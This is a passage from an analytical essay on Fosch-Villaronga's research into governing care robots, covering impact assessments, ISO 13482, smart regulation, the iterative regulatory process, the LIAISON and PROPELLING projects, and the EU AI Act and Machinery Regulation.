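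At dinnertime the chair beeps until Anna takes it back, even when she has other plans. Fosch-Villaronga suggests that she and the home agree beforehand what should happen when she wants to stay out with her family.

The chairs are supposed to save up to 3,000 hours of work a year, which the nurses could spend with residents, but Anna sees the nurses less than before. The thesis recommends using robots to help staff, not replace them. This may be hard to enforce, since workers at the hospital in Asturias told Fosch-Villaronga that the trolleys were taking their jobs. The manager decides whether nurses spend the extra hours with residents, and could use the time saved to cut the wage bill instead.

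In the darkest scenario, Anna tries to end her life by driving her chair down the stairs. The chair prevents it and alerts the home. Fosch-Villaronga's discussion favours preventing such acts, but his summary leaves the system to decide between her free will and her safety. A design team should surely make that decision before anyone uses the chair.

The thesis proposes cheaper technology and grants for people who need it to address justice. Fosch-Villaronga also interviewed Andrea Sundaram, a wheelchair user and doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, who told him that designers do not really take users into account, especially when designing the controls. This is only one interview, but it usefully adds a real user's view to a case with an invented resident.

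The recommendations fill several pages and vary widely in quality. An engineer can act on the advice to mark glass walls, which current lasers have trouble detecting, on the chair's map. It is harder to act on the statement that respect for social norms is crucial.

Some recommendations also conflict. To improve safety, the thesis suggests letting elderly drivers make fewer of their own decisions, but it also recommends that elderly people decide about their own welfare. The method has no rule for choosing between the two. Leenes and colleagues met the same problem with rights in general. The method's eight headings don't remove it, but they do at least show the designer the conflict.

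The case also has some inconsistencies. Queen Charlotte has fifty chairs in one passage and twenty-five in another, which hardly matters because the home is fictional. More seriously, the thesis applies ISO 13482 to the chair throughout, although the chair can travel at 30 km/h and the standard excludes robots faster than 20 km/h. A careful assessor should have caught this mismatch at the second step.

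### Evidence for the method, and the AI Act

Fosch-Villaronga concludes that the individual robot matters more than its category. Two personal care robots may need to comply with different rules, or with the same rule for different reasons. The right to transfer personal data is especially important with an exoskeleton, for example, because a new device needs the record of how its wearer walks. He recommends a compulsory assessment of this kind, covering all areas of impact, before a robot is used. He concedes that it takes time and people from several disciplines.

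The evidence that the care robot impact assessment works is thin. Fosch-Villaronga reports "conceptual" tests at Adele Robots, a Spanish company, and at research centres at Tufts University and the Swiss institute EPFL, but gives no results from them. In the thesis he carried out the assessments himself. They show that a lawyer who knows a lot about robots can use the method to find problems that general guidelines miss, but not that a manufacturer could do the same or that the robots would be safer. A better test would be to give the method to engineers with a real product and compare the risks they found with the accidents and complaints that followed.

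EU law now requires some of what he wanted. According to *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, the EU's new Machinery Regulation sets a minimum level of safety for robots but leaves the broader questions open. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, goes further. Under Article 27, certain organisations, mainly public bodies and private companies that provide public services, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk AI systems. They have to describe how they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it may cause, how people will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong.

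These questions resemble Fosch-Villaronga's four steps, but he wanted the developer to carry out the assessment while designing the robot. Article 27 puts the duty on the organisation that uses the system, usually after somebody else has finished building it. By then a nursing home can change its routines or refuse to buy the robot, but can't easily redesign it.

Article 27 also covers fewer machines. It applies to uses of AI that the Act lists, such as deciding who receives public benefits, but not to a system that counts as high-risk only because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine. Queen Charlotte could therefore probably start using Anna's chair without an Article 27 assessment, unless the chair also did something on the list, such as reading her emotions.

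## Keeping rules up to date: soft law, smart regulation and the iterative process

To keep rules up to date as robots change, Leenes and colleagues advise regulators to fill in the details of legislation with soft law, meaning non-binding rules such as technical standards and codes of conduct. They also recommend "smart regulation", which means combining several instruments, consulting people other than officials and manufacturers as well, and revising the rules periodically. Fosch-Villaronga has devoted much of his research since 2017 to how such revision could work in practice.

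### Soft law and technical standards

Research teams from several countries often develop a robot together, so no single national parliament can regulate the whole process. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), an independent body that publishes technical standards, can write one set of requirements for all of them. Its committees can also revise a standard without waiting for a legislature. Leenes and colleagues add that companies may be more willing to follow a code of conduct they chose to adopt.

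But an international standard has to fit many legal systems, so the authors expect it either to stick to undisputed general principles or to give little more than detailed advice on safe design. An ISO committee might agree on how hard a robot arm may press against a person, for example, but probably not on whether a nursing home may replace its night staff with robots. Companies can also choose to follow only the parts that suit them, and the private organisations that write standards may not hear from the public. The authors cite a study of drone regulation in Canada, where civil society groups had no part in the process. They conclude that soft law can complement binding rules based on rights but should not replace them.

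Soft law is less voluntary than it sounds. In *Robots, standards and the law*, Fosch-Villaronga and Golia (2019) point out that a company that ignores a standard may lose access to a market or a public contract, which can hurt it more than a legal penalty. Governments depend on standards too, because adopting one is cheaper than writing their own rules. Manufacturers have most of the technical knowledge and can afford to sit on standards committees for years, while consumer groups and poorer countries often can't. Legislation usually protects a wider range of interests, but engineers may find it too abstract to apply.

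EU law gives some standards extra force. At the European Commission's request, the European standards organisations can adopt an ISO standard as a "harmonised standard". If a manufacturer follows it, authorities presume the product meets the matching legal requirements. Fosch-Villaronga, Shaffique and colleagues (2025), in *Science for Robot Policy*, note that this presumption is a main reason people regard harmonised standards as binding in practice. ISO 13482 has this status for personal care robots under the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive. A committee with no democratic mandate has therefore largely determined what makes such a robot legally safe.

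Even so, the standard may have little effect where people use the robot. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) notes that Britain's workplace safety regulator arguably covers personal care robots in hospitals and care homes, but that nobody oversees the same robots in private homes.

Fosch-Villaronga and Golia would keep standards but object to governing robots by standards alone. One of their proposals is to collect the results of companies' impact assessments in shared databases, so that lawmakers can learn from them. These databases became a central part of Fosch-Villaronga's later work.

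### Smart regulation and the reform of medical device law

Smart regulation began in environmental policy. Leenes and colleagues contrast it with laws meant to last for decades. They want professional bodies, interest groups and industry associations to take on some of the regulator's work. These groups might issue warnings or guidance before anyone considers a ban.

Three tools keep the rules under review. A regulatory impact assessment estimates the effects of a rule beforehand, and a periodic evaluation checks them afterwards. A sunset clause ends the rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. For example, a licensing scheme for delivery robots could expire after five years, which would give parliament a reason to look at the accident figures before renewing it.

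The authors use the EU's reform of medical device law as an example of how not to update rules. The reform began in 2008 and was still unfinished when they wrote in March 2017. They found three main weaknesses in the old directives: devices for enhancing healthy people could fall outside the law, the rules on clinical testing were thin, and connected devices were vulnerable to cyberattack. The draft Regulation dealt with the first two but, in their view, neglected cybersecurity. This was a serious omission because someone who breaks into a connected implant might be able to injure its wearer. The American regulator had published guidance on cybersecurity in 2005 and 2014.

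They proposed combining several modalities of regulation. Legislation would set general principles, independent technical bodies would turn them into demanding security standards, and manufacturers would build security measures and checks into the device from the design stage.

The EU adopted the final text, Regulation 2017/745, on 5 April 2017, about two weeks after the article appeared. The regulation does more on cybersecurity than the article might suggest. Annex I requires manufacturers to consider information security when they develop software, and to set minimum IT security measures, including protection against unauthorised access. These duties are broad and leave the detail to standards and guidance, so the written rules are fairly close to the mix the authors wanted.

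The Regulation also contains much fuller rules on clinical investigations. It treats enhancement more narrowly, covering a fixed list of products without a medical purpose, including some cosmetic implants and brain-stimulation equipment. An exoskeleton that makes a healthy worker stronger is not on the list.

The complaint about speed has held up better. The Regulation did not apply until May 2021, thirteen years after the reform began. Even then, Drukarch, Calleja and Fosch-Villaronga (2023) report in *An iterative regulatory process for robot governance*, makers of rehabilitation robots could expect few harmonised standards, or none, under the new law until May 2024.

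Leenes and colleagues acknowledge that smart regulation has risks. Companies may capture the process and turn the rules to their own advantage, frequent revision makes the law less certain, and a flexible rule achieves very little if nobody enforces it. Capture seems the most serious risk, because each review is another chance to lobby and manufacturers can afford to attend them all. Leenes and colleagues again rely on fundamental rights to settle the conflict between flexibility and certainty, which leaves open how often to revise a rule and on what evidence.

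### The iterative regulatory process

Fosch-Villaronga studied the question of evidence as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Twente in 2017 (biographical note in *On Healthcare Robots*, 2021). The main result was a theoretical model, which Fosch-Villaronga and Heldeweg (2018), in *"Regulation, I presume?" said the robot*, call an iterative regulatory process. They argue that robot developers have no formal way to report back to the people who write the rules. A developer who spends months trying to comply with the law learns which parts are unclear or contradictory, but that knowledge then goes unused. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution had suggested an agency for robotics, but Fosch-Villaronga and Heldeweg thought a coordinating agency would probably be ineffective without a formal process for exchanging information.

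Their process forms a loop:

1. Before anyone uses the robot, its developer carries out an impact assessment and records the legal and ethical problems. The care robot impact assessment is one way to do this.
2. The places where people evaluate robots supply further data.
3. Once a rule has been in force for a while, an evaluation of the legislation uses this information to judge how well the rule works.
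4. The rule-maker revises it. The new version serves as a temporary benchmark for later robots, and their developers begin the loop again.

A robot that feeds people shows how this might work. Drukarch and colleagues describe one that combines a wheelchair, an industrial arm and a feeding function, and may fit no existing legal category. Its developer could report that the rules cover the wheelchair and the arm separately but not together. A test centre could then measure what the arm does when the user suddenly leans forward. A legislator could use both pieces of evidence to decide whether to write a new rule or clarify an old one. The authorities could start the revision themselves or at the developer's request.

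The model gives rule-makers better information than occasional public consultations would, but much of it comes from the companies they regulate. A developer has much more reason to report that a rule is confusing or expensive than to report that its robot hurt someone. Independent test centres would help, provided that someone other than the developers pays for them.

### What LIAISON tested

LIAISON, a project led by Fosch-Villaronga, was an attempt to put the model into practice. An earlier EU-funded project, COVR, had built an online toolkit that helps developers find the safety laws and standards for their robots. The LIAISON researchers investigated whether they could also use the toolkit to pass information from developers to regulators. In the full design, developers would report gaps while using the toolkit, researchers would gather the reports in a shared database, and regulators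 would use them to revise the rules. The toolkit would then display the revised rules.

The team tried out only parts of this. They reviewed the literature on three standards, for personal care, rehabilitation and agricultural robots, and held three formal meetings with representatives of ISO and the Commission. They sent surveys through social media and two European robotics networks, and ran workshops, including some at the European Robotics Forum in April 2021. Developers, policymakers, academics, ethicists and representatives of interest groups took part. The shared database was a Google Sheets file. In a 2021 conference version of the paper, Drukarch, Calleja and Fosch-Villaronga wrote that policymakers would get access to it "in due time". By 2023 the team had used the data to draw up recommendations.

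Some developers found ISO 13482 easy to follow, and respondents thought its language and layout were clear. Others wanted more concrete examples and better guidance on testing. The biggest problem was the standard's scope. It applies to personal care robots but never defines personal care, and it excludes medical devices, although many robots fall between the two. One respondent working on exoskeletons did not know whether she also had to follow the medical device rules. A developer who guesses wrongly may face penalties or, worse, leave out a safeguard that the user needs.

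The standard also requires that a robot's wrong decisions cause no "unacceptable risk of harm", but doesn't explain which risks are acceptable. Workshop participants wanted the standard to give more consideration to children, elderly people and pregnant women, whose bodies and reactions differ from those of the average adult. ISO's working group had already planned to reconsider the definition of personal care robots with these users in mind, but Drukarch and colleagues found no such change in the 2020 revision.

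This is a difficulty for the iterative process, which is based on the assumption that rule-makers mainly lack information. Here they apparently knew about the problem and did not address it. A better database would not have helped much unless someone also had a duty to respond to its contents.

The other standards had similar gaps. The one for agricultural machines left out small autonomous robots, and participants disagreed about whether robots counted as agricultural machinery at all. Six of fifteen respondents thought ISO's five-year cycle for revising standards was too long, and nine disagreed. Some participants argued that a new field needs time to gain experience, and that too many updates would make standards less dependable. Leenes and colleagues had the same worry about legal certainty.

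The survey evidence is weak. The largest group had only 33 respondents, and people who have had problems with standards are probably more likely to answer a survey about them. A few of the figures also can't be right. For example, the paper reports that 28% of 27 respondents saw no link between robot development and rule-making, but 7 respondents would be 26% and 8 would be 30%. The qualitative findings are more useful, since one puzzled exoskeleton developer is enough to show that a category is unclear.

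Drukarch and colleagues conclude that the LIAISON model has "proven to be a valuable tool". They show that developers can identify real faults in a standard and that several people involved liked the idea. An ISO representative thought cooperation could be very useful. But the paper reports no rule that changed because of the project, so the last and most important part of the loop, revising the rules, remained untested.

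### Experiments and *Science for Robot Policy*

PROPELLING, a companion project, collected evidence from tests of exoskeletons. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues describe its main results in *Science for Robot Policy*. The researchers measured signs of stress in users and concluded that ISO 13482 should treat fear of falling as a hazard. They also found that an automatic stop meant to protect users could throw them off balance on stairs or a slope. The robots, test methods and standard all took too little account of differences between bodies, including between women's and men's.

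This is better evidence than an opinion survey because the researchers looked at what happened to people wearing the machines. They recommended that the standard give manufacturers more guidance on users with different physical characteristics. The European Commission gave the research an EU Product Safety Award. ISO later drafted a revision that drops the category of personal care robot. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues attribute this 2024 draft to ambiguities in the old standard and do not claim that their projects caused it.

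*Science for Robot Policy* comes from Safe and Sound, Fosch-Villaronga's project for the European Research Council, and expands the 2018 loop into five steps. Researchers first identify the law that applies to a robot. They then look for risks that this law does not cover, using published research, interviews and less formal sources such as company websites. Members of the team have written two reviews for this purpose, one on social robots and one on robots that physically assist people.

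Experiments come next, and they become more realistic as the robot develops. A simulator is enough for an early idea, while a physical robot can go to a test centre, such as the mock home at the University of León. People then try the robot in a "living lab", an ordinary community setting where researchers can observe everyday use. This can reveal problems that don't appear in a test centre. For example, the humanoid robot Pepper works well in controlled conditions but struggles in crowds, partly because its fan is next to its microphones. Finally, the researchers follow robots already on the market. The authors admit that companies may hide accidents for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity, and they suggest a central system for reporting them.

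The last two steps turn the results into something a legislator can use. Suppose researchers first establish from the raw data that 30% of a robot's breakdowns happen in narrow spaces. "Knowledge brokers", people who understand both research and policymaking, would then explain that badly calibrated sensors are the cause and that the safety standard may need to change. This fills a gap in the earlier model, which gave nobody the job of interpreting the evidence. But it gives the brokers a lot of influence, and the main proposed safeguard is that brokers should be open about their own values and biases.

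Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues call RoboLaw a top-down project because it assessed robots under existing law. Their own method also starts with existing law, but it would keep testing the rules as the robots change.

Nobody has yet tried all five steps together. The authors cite LIAISON and PROPELLING as validation, but both projects came before the model and tested only parts of it. They propose future checks: asking stakeholders whether the results are useful, counting publications and citations, and seeing whether other researchers can repeat the method. Citations would show that academics had noticed the work, but not that the rules had improved. It would be better to check whether regulators changed a rule because of the evidence, and whether fewer people were hurt afterwards.

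The authors acknowledge that experiments are expensive and that elections or interest groups may prevent a legislature from acting on sound results. They hope that the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, will adopt the model.

### Sandboxes, standards and the AI Act

Parts of the same idea are now in EU law. The AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before putting it on the market. The authority writes a report when the company leaves the sandbox. Each year it must also report what it has learned and, where relevant, recommend revisions to the Act. These reports create a formal route from developers back to the rule-maker, which Fosch-Villaronga and Heldeweg found missing in 2018.

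Companies that follow the authority's guidance in good faith are also protected from administrative fines under the Act, though not from claims for damage. This may make them more willing to disclose problems. Drukarch and colleagues considered sandboxes compatible with LIAISON, but wanted it to start as early as the first design and to correct technical standards as well.

The version of the Act adopted in 2024 also requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices need changing. The Act relies on harmonised standards for technical detail, as the law on machinery does. These standards were late, which was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to delay the duties for high-risk systems.

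According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those duties were due to apply. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The EU has shown that it can revise a technology law quickly, but it did so because the soft law was unfinished, not because tests had shown that the rules were wrong. The change also showed companies that had prepared for August 2026 that flexible regulation can reduce legal certainty.

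The new Machinery Regulation, which replaces the 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027 and bears more directly on care robots. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* identifies three relevant changes. The Regulation requires supervision of autonomous machines, limits what a machine may learn to do on its own, and covers spaces that people and robots share, whereas older safety rules mostly kept them apart. It also requires manufacturers to consider the psychological stress of working with a machine. LIAISON's participants had wanted standards to cover psychological effects. However, neither Drukarch and colleagues nor Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues document any influence of LIAISON on the Regulation or the AI Act.
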